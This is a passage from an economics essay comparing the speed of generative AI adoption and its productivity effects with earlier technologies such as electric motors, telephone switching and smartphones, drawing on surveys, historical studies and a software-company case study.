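If we count from ChatGPT and the IBM PC of 1981, AI reached this level of adoption more than three times as fast as computers and almost twice as fast as the internet. If we instead count from GPT-2 and the computers of 1977, AI was a little over twice as fast as computers and slightly slower than the internet.

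GPT-2 seems too early a starting point. People bought the computers of 1977 and used them for games, accounts and letters, whereas GPT-2 mainly continued whatever text a user gave it, and few people outside research tried it. A closer equivalent might be its successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to other companies in June 2020. AI reached 45% of workers about six years after that, which is as long as the internet took.

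We can avoid choosing a starting date by comparing how fast technologies grew once they had reached similar levels of adoption. A different starting date shifts the adoption curve left or right but does not change its slope. Computer use at work grew by 2.3 percentage points a year from 1984 to 1993. Internet use at work grew by 6.5 points a year from 1997 to 2001, and smartphone ownership by 6.7 points a year from May 2011 to the end of 2014. Generative AI use at work grew by 6.8 points a year from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026.

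By this measure, AI is spreading among workers about as fast as smartphones and the internet did, which is fast but not unprecedented. Use for any purpose is growing somewhat faster, at eight to ten percentage points a year, depending on whether the calculation ends in August or May 2026. Even this comparison slightly favours AI, because a smartphone costs hundreds of dollars, while a person can become an AI user by asking one free question.

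### How much of the work involves AI

The Real-Time Population Survey also asks users how many days they used AI and for how long. Respondents choose from ranges, so their answers give a lowest and a highest possible number of hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming report the midpoint in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours*. In their 2024 paper, the range was 1% to 5% of all working hours, so the midpoint is a rough figure.

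According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, generative AI assisted with 4.1% of US working hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, workers' own estimates of the time it saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all working hours. In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is 53 minutes per worker, averaged over users and non-users.

Most of the increase in AI-assisted hours came from new users. The share of workers who had used AI for their jobs in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing the assisted hours by the number of these users gives about 14.5% of an average user's working time at the start and 16% at the end. Each user relied on AI only slightly more, even though the models improved a great deal in those two years. In the August 2026 wave, AI assisted with 5.3% of work hours, which again gives no sign that each user's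 reliance on it is growing quickly.

Averages could hide a few occupations where AI already does most of the work. To check, Bick and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation in the O\*NET database between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked each worker which tasks they performed and which they regularly used generative AI for. They describe the result as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but no task is done with AI by more than 70% of the workers who perform it.

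The tasks with the highest AI use are mostly reading and writing. A summary of the same research, Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that 61% of people who read documents to gather technical information use AI for it, as do 61% of those who prepare research reports. Adoption exceeds 50% in fewer than 3% of tasks. Nobody in the survey reported using AI to drive a truck or collect samples from patients. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different parts of the job.

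These results also cast doubt on measures based on records of chatbot conversations, including Massenkoff and McCrory's. Software that sorts the conversations into tasks usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it tends to assign generic labels. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset are classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. When a lawyer edits a contract, the software may label the work as editing rather than drafting a legal document. Surveys have a different weakness, because they rely on people to remember and report what they did.

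People who already use generative AI may still come to use it more. Bick and colleagues find that people who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and that people who use it for one part of their job are more likely to use it for others. This would make sense if the effort of learning to use AI comes only once. But experienced users may have been the most enthusiastic from the start, so newer users may not follow the same path.

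In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion say they are scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. This figure also counts adopters, and a company could be scaling agents in customer service while people do nearly all its other work.

### What a smartphone-like curve can tell us about automation

We can use the adoption curve to estimate roughly when most of the workers who will ever use today's kind of AI will be using it. The main uncertainty is the ceiling, meaning the share of workers who will ever use it. We know where smartphone adoption stopped growing, but for AI at work, a curve with a ceiling of 60% fits the 2024 and 2026 results exactly as well as one with a ceiling of 90%.

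| Assumed ceiling | r | Workers using AI in spring 2030 | Date when use reaches 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of workers | 0.51 | 58% | mid-2028 |
| 90% of workers | 0.31 | 70% | mid-2033 |

Both curves also give about 40% for August 2025, when the survey found 37%, so the intermediate data do not help much in choosing a curve. The ceiling could plausibly be 60% if many manual workers never find a use for chatbots, or 90% if AI becomes part of the software and devices that almost everyone uses at work.

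Neither curve implies anything close to broad automation. AI saves 2.2% of all working hours and 45% of workers use it, so the average user saves about 5% of their working time. If every worker used AI and saved as much time as current users, it would save about 5% of all working hours. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who have not adopted AI tend to have jobs for which it is less useful. Adoption can only roughly double before every worker uses AI, so for AI to do most of the economy's work, the share of work it does for each user would have to grow more than tenfold.

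The history of smartphones does not show whether that will happen. Smartphones became more useful as developers wrote more apps, but a person still had to operate them, so ownership could reach 91% while people still did nearly all the work. The formula also assumes a fixed ceiling, but the share of tasks that AI could do can keep rising as long as the technology improves. The speed of that improvement is unrelated to how quickly people bought phones.

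Adoption surveys could miss the start of broad automation. If a company that already uses chatbots gave half its work to AI agents, the Census Bureau would still count it as one AI-using firm. An employee who went from asking a chatbot for help once a day to supervising fifty agents would still count as one user. These changes would appear first in the share of tasks that workers hand over completely, the amount of computing that firms buy, and output per employee.

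## Why did major technologies take decades to change how work is done?

Electric motors began driving factory machines in the United States around 1883. They did not supply half of factory power until 1919, and manufacturing productivity did not start growing quickly until the 1920s. Steam engines took even longer to spread beyond mines. Before these machines changed work much, engineers had to improve them, and factory owners had to redesign workplaces, replace equipment that still worked and learn new procedures. Economists use the term "complementary investment" for the new equipment, training, procedures and organisation that a technology needs before it pays off.

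AI has had little measurable effect on the productivity of the US economy so far. We would expect this whether AI is going through a similar delay or its effect will always be small.

### Early steam engines were only good for pumping

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. The engine filled a cylinder with steam and sprayed in cold water, which condensed the steam and let air pressure push the piston down. Reheating the cylinder for every stroke used so much coal that the engine was worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. The piston also moved up and down, which suited a pump but not a saw or a grindstone. Some factory owners got around this by using the engine to pump water uphill, then letting the water turn a wheel as it flowed back down.

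In 1769, James Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel. This kept the cylinder hot and cut fuel use by more than half. In the 1780s, Watt's engines began to turn wheels smoothly enough to drive factory machines, but they were still too heavy to move themselves. Locomotives and practical steamships appeared only in the early 1800s. Locomotives needed high-pressure steam, which allowed much smaller engines. Even then, steam engines were too heavy for most farm fields.

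Even eager buyers could not have avoided most of this delay, because nobody had yet invented the engines they needed. The equivalent delay for AI is the wait for systems that are capable enough, and it would end when they arrived, even if businesses had done nothing to prepare.

### Factories had to be redesigned for electric motors

Electric motors were good enough for many factories by the 1890s, but most owners gained little from the way they used them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories before electricity, where one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

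At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s, some began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, a method engineers called group drive. Others put a motor on every machine. This method, unit drive, became the usual arrangement only in the 1920s.

Factories that switched to electric motors had much more to gain from better layouts than from lower fuel bills. Devine reports that group drive typically saved 20% to 25% of a factory's coal, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. With unit drive, a factory owner could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker wrote that manufacturers often reported 20% to 30% more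 output with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving US factory machines |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

The figure for 1919 comes from David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, and the others from Devine. David and Wright also show that the benefits came late. For about three decades, US manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. The improvement reached nearly every branch of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause.

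Electricity was one of several causes. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and David and Wright find that industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Power from regional utilities also became much cheaper after about 1914. The delay depended partly on events that had little to do with motors or factory layout, so it might have been shorter or longer in another country or decade.

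The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. According to a speech published by the San Francisco Fed (2026), electricity took nearly 100 years to raise productivity growth, counting from Michael Faraday's experiments around 1830. It took about 40 years counting from the first factory motors. If we apply the shorter delay to AI and start with ChatGPT in 2022, productivity would surge in the early 2060s. If we start with the first AI research in the 1950s, the surge would have come in the 1990s with the shorter delay and would come in the 2050s with the longer one.

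### Old factories were still worth running

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of the delay in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He argued that factories were slow to electrify largely because replacing "still serviceable manufacturing plants" was unprofitable (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

An owner might sensibly keep a worse factory because it is already paid for. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100 in wages, fuel and materials for each unit it makes. A new electric factory would cost only $80 a unit to run, plus $30 a unit to repay the cost of building it. The owner of the steam factory would therefore spend $100 a unit by keeping it and $110 by replacing it. Someone who has no factory yet must pay for a building either way. If a new steam factory would also cost $30 a unit to build, its total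 would be $130 a unit, so the electric factory would be cheaper for them.

Electricity therefore spread fastest where companies were already building new factories. Devine gives the example of the Keating Wheel Company, which in 1897 built a factory with six wings that shafts and belts could hardly have reached. Many more companies built new plants in the 1920s, when investment was high. But in 1962, a shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old overhead shafts.

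### People had to learn how to use the new machines

A factory owner could know that unit drive was better without knowing how to lay out a particular textile mill or print shop. David argued that architects and engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, and that this work gradually gave enough people the experience to do it everywhere.

Computers followed a similar pattern. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) then grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, according to the economist Chad Syverson (Economic Innovation Group, 2026). In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, an interview with Krugman (2025), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson attributes more of this boom to business software than to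 the internet. Companies used the software to manage suppliers and customers, and changed their procedures to suit it. According to Mint, much of the improvement came from shops, which used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock.

The boom was also short. Productivity growth fell back to about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, even though computers kept improving and smartphones had arrived. The gains from a technology can therefore be brief even when they take a long time to arrive.

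### Horses, telephone operators and chess players

People kept working in factories that had electric motors and in offices that had computers. Cases where a machine eventually took over the worker's job are more useful for estimating how the transitional period might end.

Railways at first increased the demand for horses. From about 1830, American trains took over long journeys, but they could not reach individual farms and shops, so more trade by rail meant more work for horses at either end. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at about 26 million around 1918. Inventors had built petrol tractors in the 1890s, but they only became light and cheap enough for ordinary farms in the late 1910s and 1920s. By 1960, only about three million horses and mules remained. Machines had therefore raised the demand for horses for almost 90 years before other machines took over the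 remaining work and replaced nearly 90% of the animals in about 40 years.

Telephone operators are a closer comparison with office work. They connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. An inventor devised an automatic switch in 1889, but *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last exchange in 1978. The usual explanations for slow adoption don't fit AT&T, which was very large, could raise capital easily, knew about automatic switches and made its own equipment.

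Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T was late to start replacing operators because it had built its prices, billing, accounting and customer service around them, so it had to change the rest of the business too. Once it had worked out how to do this, the spread was slow, they argue, because automatic switching was still only worthwhile in large exchanges. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, but one with 10,000 has about 50 million, so manual switching became much harder as cities grew. Small towns could manage with operators for decades longer.

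*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) finds that when a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. A decade later, women who had been operators in those cities were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to have lower-paid jobs. Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to have jobs as before, often as typists, secretaries or restaurant staff. Nationally, the number of operators probably didn't peak until around 1970, because people made far more calls and operators still handled long-distance calls and office switchboards.

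Some technologies spread much faster. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers could plant without changing much else, and vaccines and antibiotics, which required no major change in how doctors worked. They conclude that a task is harder to automate if many other tasks depend on it. Electricity and telephone switching are therefore poor guides to uses of AI that fit easily into existing work, though they may be better guides to using AI to replace an employee whose work affects every department.

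Chess has no workplace to redesign, so it shows how long people can stay useful when only the machine's ability matters. A chess program first competed in tournaments against people in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, two amateurs with ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine and when to trust which program. As programs improved, this skill became less valuable, and by roughly the mid-2010s a person had little to add, though no single match settled the question.

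| Old worker | First useful machine | Peak of the old worker | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft horses (US farms) | railways from about 1830, tractors from the 1890s | about 1918 | nearly 90% gone by 1960 |
| Telephone operators (US) | automatic switch, 1889 | just before each city converted; nationally about 1970 | 1919 to 1978 for AT&T's local calls |
| People choosing chess moves | tournament program, 1967 | 1997, when a computer beat the champion | about the mid-2010s, when human help stopped mattering much |

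In each case, demand for the workers that machines eventually replaced held up long after the first useful machine appeared. High employment among people who work with AI is therefore weak evidence that AI will not replace them later. But we chose these cases because we already know that replacement happened, so we can't use them to estimate how likely it is for other kinds of work. The chess case also leaves out that professional players still earn a living because audiences want to watch people play.

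### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment can make a technology appear to lower productivity at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that official statistics understate productivity growth when firms begin to adopt a general-purpose technology and overstate it later. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, forming a J.

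Statisticians count some investments as output but not others. If a company pays its employees to build an office, the office counts as output. If it pays them to redesign its procedures or train their colleagues, the wages count as a cost, but the better procedures and skills usually don't count as output.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods to redesign the company's procedures for AI. In the third year, those ten return to production, and the new procedures let every worker produce 15% more.

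| Year | Workers producing goods | Workers redesigning procedures | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and rises by 28% in the third. In the last column, the redesign counts as output worth what the ten workers would otherwise have produced, so productivity stays level for two years and then rises by 15%.

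A second error makes the later figures too high. The redesign cost $2 million in lost production, and the company now uses the new procedures much as it would use a machine. If a $2 million machine would have to earn 20% a year to cover wear and a normal profit, then $400,000 of the $1.5 million in extra output is the return on that investment. Economists who don't count the new procedures as capital will record a 15% gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, when the true gain is about 11%.

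The dip is much shallower for a whole economy, because companies reorganise at different times. If American firms moved 1% of all working hours from production to preparing for AI, measured output would be about 1% too low, which is less than six months of growth at the recent rate. Growth would look slow only while that share was rising, since a constant share lowers measured output but not its growth rate.

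Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for measurement errors related to computers, software and research, total factor productivity in the United States was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap was still widening decades after computers entered offices, but only by about 0.3 percentage points a year, so this kind of error cannot explain most of the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. When they looked at AI in 2018, they found its effect on measured productivity was small but growing.

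### Has AI raised productivity yet?

US productivity growth has risen recently, but mostly for reasons other than AI. Syverson's article for the Economic Innovation Group puts growth in output per hour at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. The increase began before ChatGPT's release, when investment in AI was still small. Syverson notes that Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic receded. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

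A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) also finds limited signs of broad change in national output and employment, although financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs found no such relationship across the economy, but did find productivity gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

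The small effect is consistent with how little of the working day involves AI. In early 2026, Mint multiplied the growth in AI-assisted hours by the typical gain from using AI, and estimated that AI had added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the previous year. Workers' own estimates of time saved imply about 0.3 points a year. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume people turn all the time they save into useful output. Even at the top of Mint's range, AI would explain only part of the increase from 1.5% to 2.2%.

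In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 69% of businesses said they used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Nine out of ten senior managers in the same survey reported no measurable improvement in labour productivity, according to Mint.

Economists disagree about how much the economy will gain from AI. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who finds it hard to see how the tasks current AI models are meant to do could produce very large economic gains. Brynjolfsson expects massive gains and has bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth in the 2020s will significantly exceed official projections.

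Today's data cannot show whether AI's effect will stay small or become large later, because the two can look the same for years. Suppose the share of working hours that AI saves follows a logistic curve, like the one that describes the spread of smartphones. A curve that never exceeds 5% and one that eventually reaches 50% can both exactly match workers' own estimates for 2024 and 2026.

| Date | Hours saved if the ceiling is 5% | Hours saved if the ceiling is 50% |
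|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Spring 2026 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Spring 2031 | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Spring 2036 | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| Spring 2046 | 5.0% | 33% |

In 2031, the two cases would still differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, which would be hard to detect in surveys that rely on people's guesses about their own time. By 2036, the difference would be obvious. The J-curve makes the early years even harder to interpret, because someone who expects a large effect can attribute disappointing productivity to investment that the statistics miss.

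That explanation would be more convincing if firms were investing heavily in new procedures and training. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms use AI only lightly and mainly pay for subscriptions. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), a later article about the survey, adds that executives perceive larger gains than can be measured. The difference could be due partly to the J-curve and partly to optimism. But if most firms are mainly buying subscriptions, they have not yet made much of the kind of investment that preceded the productivity surge of the 1920s. Either that investment is still to come, or AI will not require it.

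Comparing industries is a better test than looking at the national average, because events such as the pandemic affect all industries to some extent. Syverson compared each sector's AI use in 2025 with the change in its contribution to productivity growth since before the pandemic. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception was retail, which improved a great deal while using little AI. Excluding retail makes the relationship more than twice as strong, but Syverson acknowledges that excluding the sector that fits worst can make a pattern appear where none exists.

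## Will businesses take up AI as slowly as earlier technologies?

Businesses will probably need many years to reorganise around AI that people still have to direct and check. AI that could take over a whole job might spread much faster, because employers could use it without redesigning the workplace first. The evidence from software, the industry where AI has spread fastest, is mixed. One company doubled its developers' output of code changes within ten months, but a much larger study found that AI users released only about 30% more software.

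### Why uptake could take decades

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, without assuming that AI research will slow down. They argue that better models change little until companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work, and that there are separate limits on how fast these later stages can happen.

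The limit on products comes from what AI has to learn. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that employees have it but have never written it down. In slides on the essay, Narayanan says that AI has finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing. This may have to happen separately in each industry, or even each company, because firms are reluctant to share sensitive data. Learning is also slower when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious road tests.

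Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in the tests but didn't help to spot new cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. This is good evidence that organisations are slow to change how they make high-stakes decisions about individuals, but most office work carries much less risk.

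Organisations can also fail to adopt a technology that would clearly help them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made quick, while the slowest steps depend on regulation or other outside constraints. In some fields, faster work may not produce much benefit. For example, if the lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to write twice as many documents, neither client is better off.

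Their most important premise is that these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better system can't remove them. They think this holds even for AI that improves its own design, although they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such AI is developed.

The economist Robin Hanson also expects AI to take decades to have an effect large enough to show up in economic growth or in the share of people who work, but he bases this almost entirely on history. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology, he recalls that economists in the late 1990s expected the internet to need decades to have a wide effect, as steam and electricity had, and he thinks they were basically right. He counts four booms in share prices and enthusiasm for automation since 1900, including the present one, which he expects to play out like the others.

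Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business, accepts that businesses took up earlier technologies slowly, but he expects generative AI to have its effects sooner because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that getting economic value from AI takes much more than that, and that many firms have found it hard. The surveys of American workers support him so far, since AI assists with only about 6% of working hours. However, three earlier booms are a small sample. Hanson also says he doesn't need to follow the technical details to see the big picture. This protects his forecast from hype, but he would also make the same forecast if AI were about to become able to do most jobs.

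The history of engines suggests a similar delay. Early engines suited only a few uses, and others became practical only after engines improved and businesses redesigned their workplaces. But large economic changes have also become faster. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so the shift to an AI-based economy might take decades. As with electricity, the end date depends on which invention counts as the start, and if the shift needs an invention that nobody has made yet, it hasn't begun.

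### A new tool or a new worker

These forecasts treat AI as a tool that firms have to learn to use. For a capable enough AI, a better comparison might be an educated immigrant entering the workforce. The economy doesn't need decades to absorb such a person, because an employer explains the job and the newcomer learns the rest by asking questions and watching colleagues.

Even so, immigrants don't always find suitable work quickly. Many can start a simple job within weeks, but a foreign surgeon may need years to get a licence, and few companies would put a stranger in charge of an important department. The comparison also applies only to AI that can learn a new job about as well as a person can. Someone can accept the comparison and still think such AI is a long way off and needs a new kind of learning algorithm.

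How quickly businesses take up AI depends on whether it complements workers or replaces them. An illustrator may take years to master new drawing software, but a customer who can get good enough pictures from an AI system can stop hiring illustrators the same day. One website owner was getting quotes from artists for decorative capital letters, and stopped looking the night he found that image generators could make them. He could judge each picture at a glance, and a bad one did almost no harm. A hospital that wanted to replace its radiologists could not check the results so easily, and mistakes could harm patients. Replacement can also be sudden in each place but slow overall, as it was for telephone operators.

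*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that electricity is the wrong comparison because every earlier technology complemented human thinking, while AI imitates it. It adds that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions, not about AI. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much change AI will eventually bring rather than how soon.

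Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that drop-in workers might arrive before firms had finished fitting weaker AI systems into their work. Firms could then skip the weaker systems, and AI's economic value would jump. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes the reasoning behind this view, which is that highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that were delaying their own deployment.

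A firm that expects drop-in AI workers soon may sensibly put off using today's AI. Suppose a company would spend $1 million fitting a current system into its work, to save $400,000 a year. If the system stays useful for five years, it saves $2 million and is worth buying. If a drop-in worker makes it obsolete after two years, it saves only $800,000, and the company loses $200,000. Low uptake today could therefore be followed by a sudden rise, although it would look the same if no rise were coming.

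Competition could force cautious firms to adopt AI faster. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could take business from slower rivals. A start-up has no old procedures to replace, like the companies that built new factories for electric motors. But it still has to win customers, and in banking or medicine it needs a licence.

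### What AI could do to speed up its own adoption

Fitting a new technology into a business takes many hours of skilled work. People had to do all of that work for electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could do much of it itself. More of the work could then happen in parallel and finish sooner.

*The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* draws on interviews that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held with institutions that help firms adopt AI. These institutions reported that managers are often unsure whether AI will pay for itself and struggle to see what problems it could solve. Managers also tend to underestimate how many parts of the firm will have to change. Many firms lack skilled staff or well-organised data, and unclear regulation discourages some from trying AI.

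A capable AI could help with all of these, but some things would still depend on other people or take time.

| What a firm needs | What an able AI could provide | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | most of the design and programming | access to the firm's systems |
| Data | sorting, cleaning and recording unwritten procedures | permission to see private information |
| Testing | simulated trials and constant monitoring | results from months of real use |
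| Staff training | lessons and answers to questions | employees' time, unless AI does the whole job |
| Liability | evidence about the risks, draft contracts | someone who agrees to pay for mistakes |
| Permits | complete applications | the regulator's decision |
| Equipment | designs and orders | factories and builders to make and install it |
| Trust | explanations and records of its work | a long enough history of good results |

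Suppose a company needs 24 months to start using an AI system, with 16 months spent on engineering, data preparation and staff training, and then eight spent waiting for a safety trial and a permit. If AI makes the first 16 months of work four times as fast, the total falls to 12 months. If AI makes that work a hundred times as fast, the total is still just over eight months, because the company still has to wait eight months for the trial and permit.

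The saving would therefore differ greatly between industries. An advertising agency needs no permit and can check a draft by reading it, so it might begin using a capable AI within days. A drug company would still have to wait for trials on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect industries to change at different speeds. But even the drug company would usually wait just several years, so such delays could last decades only if regulators or voters chose to keep AI out, or if the necessary equipment took that long to build.

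### Friction or missing abilities

Businesses may use AI lightly because they are slow to change, or because AI can't yet do more of their work. If they are mainly slow to change, the transitional period could continue long after AI becomes able to do most jobs. But if the main cause is AI's missing abilities, firms are already using it about as much as is worthwhile, and their use could increase greatly soon after it improves.

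Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in 2025 that missing abilities are the main cause of slow adoption. He thinks large companies haven't reorganised around language models because the models can't learn a job over weeks and months as an employee does. If they could, he thinks firms would take them on more easily than they hire people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in 2026 that friction also slows adoption, because large companies have to go through legal, security and purchasing checks even when a product already works. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, but not instantly.

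Patel has also suggested that a company could copy an AI worker along with everything it had learned. According to *Lab vs. Life*, he imagines Google making a million copies of AI systems equivalent to its star engineers, including their judgement and tacit knowledge. Such copying would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about tacit knowledge, because only one copy would have to learn how each office works. Copying would help less across companies, since rivals would have good reason to keep private what their own copies had learned.

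There is evidence for both explanations. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities but did substantially worse on a task beyond them. Those consultants had the tool and were willing to use it, so friction wasn't the problem. But friction did slow the uptake of ChatGPT's thinking models before OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to them automatically.

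People can also overestimate the benefits of AI. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then and may no longer slow programmers down, but people's impressions of their own speed may still be unreliable.

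Sarma and colleagues think we may not be able to settle the dispute until much more capable systems face these obstacles. It would help to know whether firms that already have access to AI and know how to use it start using it much more when a better model comes out, and software companies are the best place to look for this.

### A company that tried to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company where conditions were unusually good for AI. The company gave developers commercial AI tools with no spending limits. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

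The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Although AI was writing most of the code, output per developer only doubled because people still had to decide what to build, instruct the AI and deal with the results.

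AI caused only part of the increase. To estimate how much, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Developers started at different times, which made it easier to separate AI's effect from events that affected everyone. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with practice. The order to double output seems to have had little direct effect.

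The main estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Developers may use AI more when they have more work to do, which would make it look more effective than it is. Two alternative methods, which compared each new user only with developers who hadn't started yet, gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

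The study couldn't determine whether better models or more practice caused the gains, because new models came out while developers were rapidly increasing their use of AI. A test for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025 found one as large as for the real releases. Even detailed records from a single firm weren't enough to separate the effect of abilities the models lacked from that of the time people need to learn to use them.

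The extra code also caused a bottleneck in code review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on fewer of the changes they approved. The share of changes that the company reversed didn't rise, but that is only a rough measure of quality.

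This supports the argument that AI can help with its own adoption, since AI did much of the checking that AI-written code had made necessary. But AI review may give developers only limited relief. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who used AI for reviews had no less difficulty with the volume of code than those who didn't. Its interviews suggest that heavy workloads may lead teams to adopt AI reviewers, which could hide some of the benefit.

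### Why more code hasn't meant as much more software

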